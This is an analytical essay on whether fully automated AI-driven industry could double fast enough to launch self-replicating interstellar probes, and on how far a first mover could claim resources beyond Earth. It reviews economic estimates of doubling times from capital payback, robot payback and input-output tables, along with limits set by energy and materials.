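# From automated industry to the first self-replicating interstellar probes

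## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A self-replicating interstellar probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that would fly to another star and use local rock and starlight to build copies of itself, which would fly on to further stars. Nobody has built one, or even a factory that could copy itself on the Moon. Astronomers took up the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly to argue about whether other civilisations exist. More recently, people who study the consequences of advanced AI have taken it up because they think automated industry might grow so fast that somebody on Earth could launch such probes soon after it got started. They also think the first to launch would have a head start in claiming what lies beyond the solar system.

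Written out, the argument has seven steps:

1. AI becomes able to do all the thinking and all the machine control that production needs, at a cost below human wages (full automation).
2. Industry on Earth, no longer short of workers, builds more of itself and doubles again and again in a short time.
3. Somebody sends a first set of equipment, a seed factory, to the Moon, an asteroid or another planet, where it makes copies of itself.
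4. The copies build solar collectors in orbit round the Sun until they have far more power than Earth has ever used.
5. That power drives a probe to a good fraction of the speed of light (written c).
6. The probe reaches another star before any rival's probe does.
7. Whoever sent it keeps what it has reached, against latecomers, for a very long time.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. Robots might run every factory on Earth and still depend, in space, on chips that no lunar factory could make. A probe might reach a star first and lose it a century later to a better-armed one. If each of the seven steps has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all of them hold is 48 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is 21 per cent. But a failed step can sometimes be bypassed. For example, Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push tiny sails to other stars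 with lasers, never assumed vast solar power in space.

The argument assumes step 1, which nobody has reached as of October 2026. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect robots to improve quickly, but they say general-purpose robots have the dexterity of "an extremely drunk person". They also grant that people would have to help build the first good ones.

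### Four terms and a formula

A replicator is a machine, or more likely a set of machines, that can make a working copy of itself from local material and energy. Living things do this, and nearly everyone who writes on the subject uses them as evidence. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, takes life as proof that matter can organise itself this way. Olson, in *Capturing the cosmos*, points to the insects he scrapes off his windscreen. Living things do show that replicators are possible, but they are weaker evidence that a factory could copy itself, since a fly eats food that other organisms have already made and a lunar factory would have to start from rock.

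The replicator becomes a probe once it has an engine, fuel and shielding. Olson's version is an automated craft that can find a world to land on, build infrastructure there and eventually copy itself. Most writers call such a craft a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

A solar swarm, which many writers call a "Dyson swarm" after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. A swarm could be enormous without coming close to surrounding the Sun. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a swarm that caught 0.1 per cent of the Sun's output and turned a tenth of that into useful work would supply more than a billion times the energy that humanity uses today.

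The doubling time is the time in which a growing stock (robots, factories, power) becomes twice as large. To get from one size to another, the stock has to double this many times:

$$\text{number of doublings} = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{final size}}{\text{starting size}}\right)$$

Growing a seed factory from 100 tonnes to 100,000 tonnes is a thousandfold increase, which takes about ten doublings (log₂(1,000) is just under 10). That is ten years if the doubling time is one year, or ten months if it is one month. A billionfold increase, roughly the increase from today's energy use to that of the small swarm just described, takes about thirty doublings.

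The schedule is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting size. A thousandfold error in the starting size shifts the schedule by ten doublings, but a tenfold error in the doubling time makes the whole schedule ten times too long or too short. Most of the serious disagreement should therefore be about doubling times, and about whether growth can keep up its pace through thirty doublings, as the formula assumes.

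The same arithmetic shows why a small lead might matter. If two rivals grow with the same constant doubling time, the leader stays ahead by a fixed factor of $2^{\text{lead}/\text{doubling time}}$. A one-year lead gives a factor of about 1.4 when industry doubles every two years, and about 4,000 when it doubles every month. If growth speeds up, the factor increases over time. In a toy case from MacAskill and Moorhouse, both rivals follow the curve $e^{t^2}$, with one a single unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is 20 times larger than its rival's at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2.

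A head start doesn't last once growth reaches a limit, if each rival has an equal territory of its own to fill. Both end up the same size, however late one of them started. The lead becomes permanent only if both rivals draw on the same limited resources, such as sunlight and asteroids, and the leader takes them.

### Where the idea came from

Von Neumann worked on the logic of self-reproduction in the late 1940s. His theory was about automata and did not include spacecraft. His machine carries a written description of itself. One unit builds whatever the description specifies, and another copies the description so that the offspring has one too.

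The idea of the spacecraft came from the search for alien civilisations. According to the website Centauri Dreams, Ronald Bracewell proposed in 1960 that a civilisation might send out probes that listen for radio signals and repeat them back to whoever made them. Building one for every star would be expensive. In 1975 Michael Hart argued that nothing in physics forbids travel between stars, that the galaxy is old enough for somebody to have settled it long ago, and that the absence of aliens on Earth therefore needs explaining. In 1980 Frank Tipler proposed that the probe carry a replicator, so that the sender would build only the first few and the rest would be made from material found at other stars. Robert Freitas published an engineering design for such a probe in the same year. Tipler thought the probes could fill the galaxy in 300 million years. Wiley collects estimates from that figure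 down to 4 million years, all of them short compared with the age of the galaxy.

Hart and Tipler wanted to show that nobody else is out there. Their reasoning relies on much the same engineering as the argument about AI, but counts slightly against that argument. For example, Wiley supposes that between 100,000 and 10 billion stellar societies have arisen in the galaxy, that at least a tenth of them send self-replicating probes, that each of those starts between one and ten missions, and that each mission reaches at least a hundredth of the galaxy. Together, these figures imply that between 100 and 100 billion probes are in our solar system now. Nobody has found any. The most obvious explanation is that there have been fewer societies than Wiley supposed, a number he took from a wide spread of published guesses. But self-replicating probes may also be much harder to make than they look.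 The absence of probes is weak evidence for this, and it doesn't show which step is the hard one.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, because a copying error might produce a strain that multiplies without limit and consumes the galaxy. Tipler had conceded the danger and proposed to prevent it through engineering. Wiley agrees with Tipler, noting that filling the galaxy needs about 100 billion acts of copying, while a human body goes through some 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without developing cancer. I would not put much weight on that ratio, since building a spacecraft is very different from dividing a cell.

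The case for built-in checks is stronger, because a designer can prevent a copy with a corrupted blueprint from ever starting up. The dispute also matters for step 7, since a claim lasts only as long as the copies keep serving whoever sent them.

The economist Robin Hanson shifted the question from whether anyone would expand to how competing colonists would behave. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of colonists who send "seeds" from star to star. It assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over an empty star system, so the first seed to land gets it. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier are the ones who travel fastest, whatever they wanted at the start. They use so many resources on speed that, on average, only one seed from each colony survives to found another.

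One of Hanson's results seems to count against an early launch. In two of the cases he works through, colonists do best to stay at home until local growth slows, because resources that are still multiplying there will produce more seeds later. An economy that doubles every few months would therefore have a strong reason to wait. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2018) describes a robotic economy with a doubling time of months or less and notes that such growth could push interest rates very high, but adds that the economy would soon reach the limits of the solar system, which would ease that pressure. On that view, fast growth delays the launch only briefly. Hanson's model also treats each colony as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out the case of two powers in one solar system that each fear the other will launch first.

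In 2013 Armstrong and Sandberg extended the argument from stars to galaxies in *Eternity in six hours*. They claimed that launching probes towards the entire reachable universe would be relatively simple for a civilisation that spans many stars, and that humanity could probably do it too. Their design involves dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors. A later paper, *Space races*, contrasts this with Hanson's model, in which colonists make short hops over many generations, giving selection time to act. Long-range probes go through few generations, so the original sender's intentions are more likely to survive, and it matters more who that sender is.

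### What there is to race for

Almost all matter and energy is beyond Earth, and almost all of that is outside the solar system. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. (MacAskill and Moorhouse print "two-billionths", which is about four times too high, but the error doesn't affect their argument.) The Sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in the Milky Way. Beyond the Milky Way, the expansion of space limits which galaxies a probe can reach. Olson puts the farthest galaxy that a probe near the speed of light could ever reach at about 16 billion light-years away today.

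Slower probes can reach far fewer galaxies. *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, gives Armstrong and Sandberg's counts as 116 million galaxies at 0.5c, 762 million at 0.8c and 4.13 billion at 0.99c. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a rounder figure of 10 billion. Even at the lowest count, the solar system is a negligible share of the total.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the clearest statement of the race, starting with the solar system. They argue that a country or company that reached its resources first could turn a temporary technological lead into a huge material one. It could come to dominate everyone else without fighting them or making them poorer in absolute terms. Latecomers would still have to escape Earth's gravity while the leader was already building in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse draw a parallel with Russia, which expanded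 its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and remains powerful because of that land. The example is selective, since Spain and Britain also turned a lead into territory but lost most of it.

Their case for a race to the stars is much shorter, a single paragraph with footnotes. Once industry exists off Earth, they write, widespread settlement of other stars looks "remarkably feasible" soon afterwards. Nothing can travel faster than light, so a first mover could be on its way before anyone could intercept it. Star systems also appear easier to defend than to attack, and if so, the first allocation of them might last indefinitely. These claims, which concern steps 5, 6 and 7, are much less secure than the claim that the resources exist. Olson denies that launching first guarantees arriving first, because a slightly faster probe can overtake.

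There are three contests, for Earth's economy, the Sun's output and other stars. A power that won either of the first two might be able to keep everyone else out of the third.

Olson also asks why anyone would send probes to the stars. Asteroid mining could pay its investors, but a probe to another galaxy would send back nothing, not even a picture, for at least 5 million years. He expects the motive to be close to religious, and the senders to be small, secretive groups. He still takes the prospect seriously because restraint fails if even one probe is ever launched. If humanity kept to a policy of staying at home for 1,000 years and then let one probe leave, the outcome for the cosmos would be the same as if the policy had never existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude from the same irreversibility that international agreements on offworld resources should be in place well before anyone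 is able to take them, while other countries could still stop a grab.

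## How fast automated industry could double with today's methods

Step 2 of the argument is that industry without workers would double repeatedly in a short time. The speed depends on how long the existing factories, power stations and tools would take to produce as much equipment again. Nobody can observe this, since no economy runs without workers, but three estimates based on figures for the present economy each come out at about a year. All three assume that AI can already do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay the same. They cover only steady growth, leaving out start-up delays, energy limits and any later acceleration.

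We can be more confident that automation would speed up growth than about the size of the increase. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate, even without automating research.

### Capital payback

Davidson and Hadshar make the simplest estimate in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. It compares the buildings and equipment in a factory with the value the factory adds each year (what it sells minus what it buys from other firms). A factory that holds $1 billion of capital and adds $1 billion of value a year can pay for a second factory in one year. If it adds half a billion, it needs two. For all US manufacturing in 2022 they get

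$$\frac{\text{capital}}{\text{value added per year}} = \frac{\$5.4\text{ trillion}}{\$2.6\text{ trillion per year}} \approx 2 \text{ years}$$

Their text prints both amounts as billions instead of trillions, and their summary table inverts the fraction, but neither error affects the result. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series for manufacturing, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes from official data, gives value added of $2.67 trillion for 2022. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a commercial copy of the official accounts, lists $2.81 trillion of capital in non-durable manufacturing and $1.85 trillion in nine branches of durable manufacturing. To reach a total of $5.4 trillion, electronics and electrical equipment would have to hold about $0.7 trillion, which is plausible. That total would also make manufacturing 16 per cent of the $33.7 trillion of private business capital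 in FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year figure. It is too optimistic in that complex factories often take more than a year to build, and robots would reduce but not eliminate the cost of labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital. But a factory without people could run day and night, which they think outweighs the labour cost. They also suppose that very capable AI managers might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and they settle on a year or less.

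That last factor accounts for most of the reduction from two years to one, and it has the least evidence to support it. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, compares plants in the third part of his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In the US statistics he uses, a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces roughly 50 per cent more from the same inputs than the average plant, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps. AI-managed plants might outperform the best existing ones, but then the factor of two to four is a guess about how much.

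The arithmetic also treats a payback time as a doubling time, which is right only if the new factories stand idle until the whole set is ready. If each one starts work as soon as it is finished, growth compounds, and the doubling time is $\ln 2/g$, or about $0.69/g$, where $g$ is the continuous growth rate per year. US manufacturing's ratio gives a rate of 0.48 a year and a doubling time of 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, the rate falls to 0.38 and the doubling time rises to 1.8 years. Two years is therefore a fair estimate from the raw figures.

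A harder problem is that US manufacturing mostly doesn't make factories. According to CEIC, more than two-fifths of its capital is in chemicals, fuel, food, drink and tobacco. Construction firms and power stations are outside the manufacturing sector. An average over everything manufacturers make could therefore be quite wrong for the things an economy needs to copy itself.

### Robot payback

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They assume that a robot under good AI control would do six times as much work, because it works day and night (a factor of three) and is more productive than the average worker (a factor of two). Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to produce. Davidson and Hadshar assume $100,000, which the robot would earn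 back in five months.

This is too short, because the $100,000 price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. The cost of a factory that lasts ten years is spread over ten years of robots. But if the robot population is to double in one year, a second factory must be built within that year, and its full cost falls on that year's robots. This raises the factory part of the price tenfold, or fivefold if the doubling time is two years.

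How much this matters depends on a number that Davidson and Hadshar don't give, the factory's share of the robot's price. Call it $F$, in thousands of dollars, and let $T$ be the doubling time in years. The robots break even when

$$240\,T = (100 - F) + F \times \frac{10}{T}$$

If the factory accounts for $20,000 of the price, $T$ is 13 months, and at $50,000 it is 19 months. $T$ would reach two years only if the whole price were factory cost. Two years is the top of the range that Davidson and Hadshar estimate with rougher reasoning.

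Their other correction is for building time. A new factory now takes one to two years to build, and doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks, at enormous extra cost, if it is possible at all. They judge that both problems fade at a doubling time of around two years, so they raise the estimate from five months to between one and two years. If half the cost of making a robot now pays for human thinking, cheap AI would halve the doubling time, so they then lower the estimate to about a year or less.

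They rightly put less weight on this estimate than on capital payback, because it scales directly with the price of a robot, which nobody knows for mass production. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and its work is worth $30 an hour, which gives a payback time of six weeks. The wage is just as uncertain. A robot is worth $240,000 a year only while human labour is scarce, and a robot population that kept doubling would soon end that scarcity. After that, everything the robots work with would limit growth.

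For comparison, the number of robots in the world last took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years while demand for them was strong. Those products drew their steel, chips and electricity from a much larger, slowly growing economy, which an economy doubling as a whole could not do. Davidson and Hadshar's main text puts the doubling time for automated industry on the order of a year, but their appendix ends with "on the order of a few years".

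### Input-output tables

How fast all industries could double together depends on what each needs from the others. Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to record this. The entry where the electricity row meets the aluminium column, for instance, is the amount of electricity used to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. In the United States, the Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the results into tables. The latest full table covers 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds, so together the tables show the inputs that production uses up and the capital it needs.

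Von Neumann worked out how fast an economy with fixed recipes could grow if it put everything it made back into production. Take a tiny economy that makes only machines and energy:

- One machine in a workshop makes one new machine a year and uses two units of energy to do it.
- One machine in a power plant makes two units of energy a year.
- One machine in ten wears out each year.

The economy starts with 100 machines and has to decide where to put them.

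| In workshops | In power plants | Energy made | New machines | Net gain after wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| 30 | 70 | 140 | 30 | 20 |

With 70 machines in the workshops, energy runs short and more than half of them stand idle, while with only 30, most of the energy is wasted. Growth is fastest with an even split, and this stays true as the number of machines increases because the recipes don't change. The maximum growth rate is 0.4 a year, which gives a doubling time of $0.69/0.4$, or about 1.7 years.

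If a power-plant machine made only one unit of energy a year, the best split would be one machine in the workshops for every two in the power plants. Growth would fall to 0.23 a year and the doubling time would rise to three years, even though the workshops were as good as before, because a supplier that needs a lot of capital slows the industries that depend on it.

For hundreds of industries the same calculation reads

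$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here $x$ lists each industry's output. $A$ gives the goods used up in production, $B$ the capital each industry needs per unit of output, and $D$ the capital that must be replaced as it wears out. Nobody consumes anything, so all output is used up in production, replaces worn-out capital, or becomes new capital. Only one growth rate $g$ lets every industry produce something with nothing left over, and it is von Neumann's maximum growth rate. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain this rate.

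Binder applies this to the 2017 US table, which covers 402 industries, and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output in about a year. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the working. It uses 398 of the industries and adds two more, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. Every industry then replaces its workers with purchases from these two. A $30,000 robot body does the work of about four people, and a server that costs $425,000 with its share of the building and power supply replaces the thinking of about 130. These are the doubling times in years:

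| How hard plants run | Labour free | Central cost of robots and chips | Ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At full capacity in existing shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Round the clock, with normal stoppages | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the year | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two rows. At central cost, robots and chips add little to the doubling time because robot manufacturing takes only 1.4 per cent of output and data centres 0.5 per cent. Machinery grows from 1.1 per cent of output today to 17 per cent, and construction from under 5 per cent to almost 20 per cent. Binder thinks the US economy would take several years to reach that mix.

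His essay says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. The table doesn't really support that, since the growth rate drops by about two-fifths in every row, although a doubling time of one to two years is still very fast by historical standards. Tenfold may also be too mild a test for chips. The central figure for the computing power needed to match a human brain comes from Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a quadrillion calculations per second would probably be enough, and the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If the requirement were a hundred times the central figure, a $425,000 server would replace one or two people.

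Binder also ran the calculation on 18 rich countries, assuming free labour and using coarser tables with 45 industries. He excludes Ireland, where multinationals book profits that inflate output, and Britain, where the capital data look faulty. The other 16 have an average growth rate of 0.54 a year, which is a doubling time of 1.3 years. Their doubling times range from 1.0 years for France to 1.8 for Germany. The United States also grows at 0.54 a year in the coarser table, compared with 0.61 in the detailed one. These results are good evidence that the US estimate is not produced by US accounting practices, but weaker evidence that the method is sound, because every estimate uses the same method. The 18 countries do not include China.

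Construction lags lower the growth rate because materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. In the economy of machines and energy, a six-month delay before each new machine starts work would lengthen the doubling time from 1.7 to 2.1 years. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. On average, materials sit unused for about half the building time, since the last ones go in just before the factory opens. Even if materials were tied up for two years in every building and six months in every piece of equipment, Binder's round-the-clock economy would double in 1.5 years. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he gives each industry its own lag and gets a growth rate of 0.68 a year, close to the 0.63 he gets with two rough averages.

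Consumption makes more difference. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would the goods going to people. Americans now reinvest far less than half. They consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder argues that rival countries and companies would reinvest most of their output to keep up with each other, but this is a claim about politics and could easily be wrong.

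*The AI Industrial Explosion* combines adjustments for robot and chip costs, more expensive mining and energy, and construction lags with a standard economic model of saving. It estimates a doubling time of 1.2 years if plants run every hour of the year, 2.2 years if they run around the clock with normal stoppages, and three years at today's plant hours. A doubling time of about a year therefore requires an economy that runs its plants continuously and consumes very little.

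The recipes are also less detailed than they appear. The official capital figures cover only about 70 broad industries, so each of the 398 industries is given the average capital intensity of its group. If one item in a group needs far more capital than the rest, the average understates its needs and the growth rate comes out too high. Nobody mass-produces general-purpose robots yet, so Binder builds the robot industry's recipe from four existing ones, chiefly machinery and electronics.

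### How much the agreement is worth

The three estimates of about a year have a good deal in common, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting capital payback to them. In his series, Binder builds on earlier work by Arnscheidt, thanks Davidson for comments, and cites Davidson and Hadshar among the estimates that his result matches. Both calculations also use official US figures for capital. Capital payback is nearly the same as the input-output calculation with a single industry, so the two could hardly have differed much.

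In official statistics, a machine's value falls as it ages, but a ten-year-old press may stamp out as many parts as a new one. If so, replacing today's capital with new equipment would cost more than its book value, and both estimates are somewhat too fast.

All three calculations use prices in place of physical quantities, which distorts some results more than others. In the economy of machines and energy, suppose the workshops spend half of what they earn on energy. Their 50 machines then add value worth 25 machines a year, so capital payback is two years. If the price of energy halves, they add value worth 37.5 machines a year and the payback falls to 1.3 years, even though no recipe has changed. The input-output calculation gives the same answer at either price because two changes cancel: each machine uses half as many dollars of energy, but each dollar of energy needs twice as much power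 plant. Prices can still distort its result where one industry sells very different goods or charges its customers different amounts. Price changes don't cancel this way in robot payback, which is a price divided by a wage.

The robot payback estimate uses separate data, so its agreement should count for more, but that agreement depends on corrections based on round numbers and judgement. The raw answer was five months, or six weeks with Binder's figures, and it reaches a year only after correcting for factory costs, building time and AI labour. Someone who expected three years could have reached that figure with slightly different corrections.

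A more independent check would start from particular machines and count what they can make. An engineer commenting on the third part of Binder's series reports doing roughly this for a machine shop that copies itself with human staff, and also getting a doubling time of about a year. The engineer calls this analysis "much cruder" than Binder's, so it adds only a little support. Together, the estimates amount to one reasonably careful calculation with some loose support. They make a doubling time between six months and three years credible for a fully automated economy using today's methods, but give no good reason to prefer one year to two.

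None of the three calculations is evidence that full automation will happen, because each assumes that no human labour is needed. Their results would be the same even if automated plants still needed many human technicians. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), made the same point, that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

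## What would slow the growth or speed it up

The doubling time of about a year applies to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metal and buildings. Today's economy makes mostly things for people to consume, so it would have to switch to making those first, and the early doublings would take longer. Later doublings could take much less than a year if production methods improved, until growth ran into limits on materials, land or heat.

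### The first few years

Binder starts with a simple model. Once AI can do all the work, investors put a fixed share of national output into a fully automated sector, which starts with nothing and reinvests everything it makes. Its capital $K$ grows from both sources:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = gK + sY$$

Here $g$ is the maximum growth rate, $Y$ is the yearly output of the old economy and $s$ is the share invested. Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy, which happens after

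$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gk}{s}\right)$$

where $k$ is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. Americans invest about 13 per cent of national output in physical capital. If all of that went to the automated sector, with $g$ at 0.6 a year and $k$ at 3, output would double in 4.5 years. If they invested only 0.1 per cent, it would take 12.5 years. A 130-fold cut in outside investment less than triples the wait, because the sector soon supplies most of its own capital.

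This model assumes that money can buy whatever the new sector needs, but there might be too few machine tools for sale at any price. Binder's fuller model, in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, therefore tracks 71 industries, each limited by the equipment it already has. A planner decides which industries to expand, while people go on consuming as much as they do now. The planner's final goal hardly matters because, over a long enough period, the quickest way to get more of anything is to move first to the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to the desired product near the end.

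Machinery and metals double within months, because the United States makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important sectors. They are already a large part of the economy, which leaves less slack to redirect, and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses them as the best single measure of the economy's size. These are the years from full automation until utilities reach each multiple of their present output:

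| Assumptions | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and chips at central cost, plants run as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and chips at central cost, plants run round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The table leaves out construction delays. With a half-year delay and half of output reinvested, round-the-clock plants would take 4.3 years for the first doubling and 2.3 for the second. For electricity, Binder rounds these to four years and two. In the slowest case he considers plausible, with a one-year delay and 30 per cent reinvested, the first doubling takes just under seven years. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, since most are still in use and much of the surplus is housing.

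The model assumes that investors react at once and that robot builders are already skilled, so a real transition could start more slowly. It could also start from a better position if companies had already spent years building automated factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect a much faster start. In their article for Forethought, AI directs human workers before robots replace them, and they claim that this stage could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. That is hard to reconcile with Binder's results, in which even a fully robotic economy running round the clock takes almost five years to produce eight times as much power.

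### Energy

Binder also calculates a payback time for each industry, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. The figures below are for plants that run round the clock, without offices or other things that only human workers need. In the second column, electricity from today's solar panels replaces fossil fuels.

| | Present energy sources | Electrified, with solar power |
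|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

Energy has the longest payback time in both columns, but with present energy sources it slows growth only a little. Oil and gas have a payback time of 41 days, not much longer than that of machine tools, and free energy would only shorten the economy's doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. In the solar economy, energy is a bottleneck. Even if everything else were free, solar panels could not double in less than about 13 months.

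Energy would probably limit sustained growth. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them at that rate would do enormous damage to the climate. At today's production costs, he estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

It seems possible to make solar panels with much less energy. Today's panels take about a year to produce the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. An economy that doubles every few months has little use for such durability. In the fourth part of his series, Binder designs a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would roll out and staple to the ground. A square metre takes 4.1 megajoules to make and averages 40 watts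 over day and night, so it produces that much energy in 28 hours. Including the energy needed to make cables, converters, batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line raises this to about ten days.

The factories that make all this also take energy to build. For example, an aluminium smelting cell has to run for 16 days before the energy in the metal it has made equals the energy that went into the cell. Binder adds up 36 such processes, which gives

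$$1 = 10.4\,g + 154\,g^2$$

where $g$ is the growth rate per day. The first term covers the grid and the second covers the factories, which weigh more heavily when growth is fast because there is less time to spread their cost over what they make. The solution is 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in building and manufacturing raise it to 16 days. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's do, the 13 days would become 32.

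These figures are a limit on how fast power could grow, not a forecast for the economy. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder accepts that they might constrain growth more than power does. Parts of his design are also unproven. Nobody yet makes its type of solar cell on a large scale, and researchers have tested the battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, though it would have to last a year.

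Materials would start to run short after a few doublings. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of power. A system supplying 100 terawatts would need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain, and one supplying 1,000 would exhaust the reserves of tin and nickel. Binder thinks seawater could provide the iodine and a different solar cell could avoid the need for caesium. He says copper would become a problem only once panels covered most of the land, at around 6,000 terawatts. But his table lists 0.88 tonnes of copper per megawatt, and at that rate known copper resources would run out at about 1,700 terawatts, though aluminium could replace some of the copper.

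Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so Binder argues that even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. But that share depends on today's ores. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that getting the present supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. An automated economy would have to find substitutes for some metals and put more effort into mining others.

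### How growth could accelerate

Growth could speed up a good deal without new technology. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* looks at what companies would change if robots cost about 8 per cent of a human wage. They could drop what only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. They could also run every plant more like the best ones, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and use more labour in place of machinery. The first change alone gives a doubling time of nine or ten months, assuming builders match the fastest construction times on record. All four together give about six and a half months.

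Some old production methods would become attractive again. Since 1947, American industry has replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital used per unit of output. As a result, the maximum growth rate has more than halved. Binder identifies 97 goods similar enough to compare across the decades, and calculates the best recipe for each from those used in five years between 1947 and 2017. Combined with most of the other changes, using these recipes brings the doubling time to between four and five months. His central range is four to eight months. The lower end is less certain, because some of the comparisons rely on inflation-adjusted sales instead of physical quantities, and a machine from 1987 may not be able to do a modern machine's job.

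Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up, so building quickly becomes more valuable. If new capital produces output at a rate $a$ but takes a time $L$ to install, the growth rate $g$ satisfies $g = a\,e^{-gL}$. Suppose $a$ is 2 per year and $L$ is six months. The delay would then lengthen the economy's doubling time from about four months to just over seven. With the same delay, doubling the productivity of capital would shorten the doubling time only to about five months, rather than halving it.

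Better technology could speed up growth further. Producers of many goods cut their costs by a roughly constant percentage each time their total past output doubles, a pattern known as an experience curve. Davidson and Hadshar use such curves to estimate that the robot population's growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the population. If this happened only because robots became easier to make, the inputs needed to make each one would fall by 13 to 50 per cent with each doubling of the population.

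The two ends of that range give very different growth times. If the first doubling takes one year, twelve doublings take 12 years at a constant pace, eight years if the pace doubles after every five doublings, and two years if it doubles after each one. In the two-year case, the last doubling would take about four hours, which no factory could manage, so growth must fall below the projected pace well before then.

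Robot prices provide some evidence of rapid learning. Forethought cites Goldman Sachs estimates that robot costs have recently fallen by 40 per cent a year, compared with the 15 to 20 per cent the bank had forecast. But cheaper robots alone would barely change how fast the economy could grow. In Binder's tables, making robots and chips free shortens the doubling time by only about a month. Doubling the growth rate would require the same kind of learning in construction, machinery and power, and robot prices are little evidence of learning in those industries.

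Davidson and Hadshar use animals to gauge how fast things that copy themselves could eventually multiply. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and a reader of their article on LessWrong notes that fruit flies can double their total mass in one to three days. Davidson and Hadshar attribute the difference to size, because a small object has more surface for its mass and so can take in material faster. They expect designers to build smaller and smaller machines, ending with nanotechnology.

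In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the engineer whose machine-shop estimate matched Binder's one-year figure similarly calculates that a workshop shrunk to a fifth of its size, with a few other improvements, could copy itself in about five weeks. But ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way when they shrink, and the small machines would eventually have to build full-sized ones.

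Animals are poor models of an industrial economy, though, since they eat ready-made food and don't smelt metal or etch chips. Some algae grow from sunlight and simple chemicals and double every couple of hours, but Binder points out that they can't generate electricity, send energy over long distances or hold up large structures. His solar calculation is better evidence for doubling times of weeks, since it counts the energy in industrial materials. It includes a plant that makes silicon switches for power converters but leaves out computer chip factories. A doubling time of a few months is therefore a reasonable guess for an automated economy that has had time to redesign itself, and a few weeks is possible but much more speculative.

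### Robots in 2026

All of this assumes machines that can do any factory job. Binder, writing in August 2026, reports that robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that language models can direct robot arms and fly drones. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for about $13,500. Tesla reportedly hopes to get its full-sized Optimus down to $20,000. Neither figure shows what a capable full-sized robot would cost, since the G1 is small and Tesla's figure is only a target.

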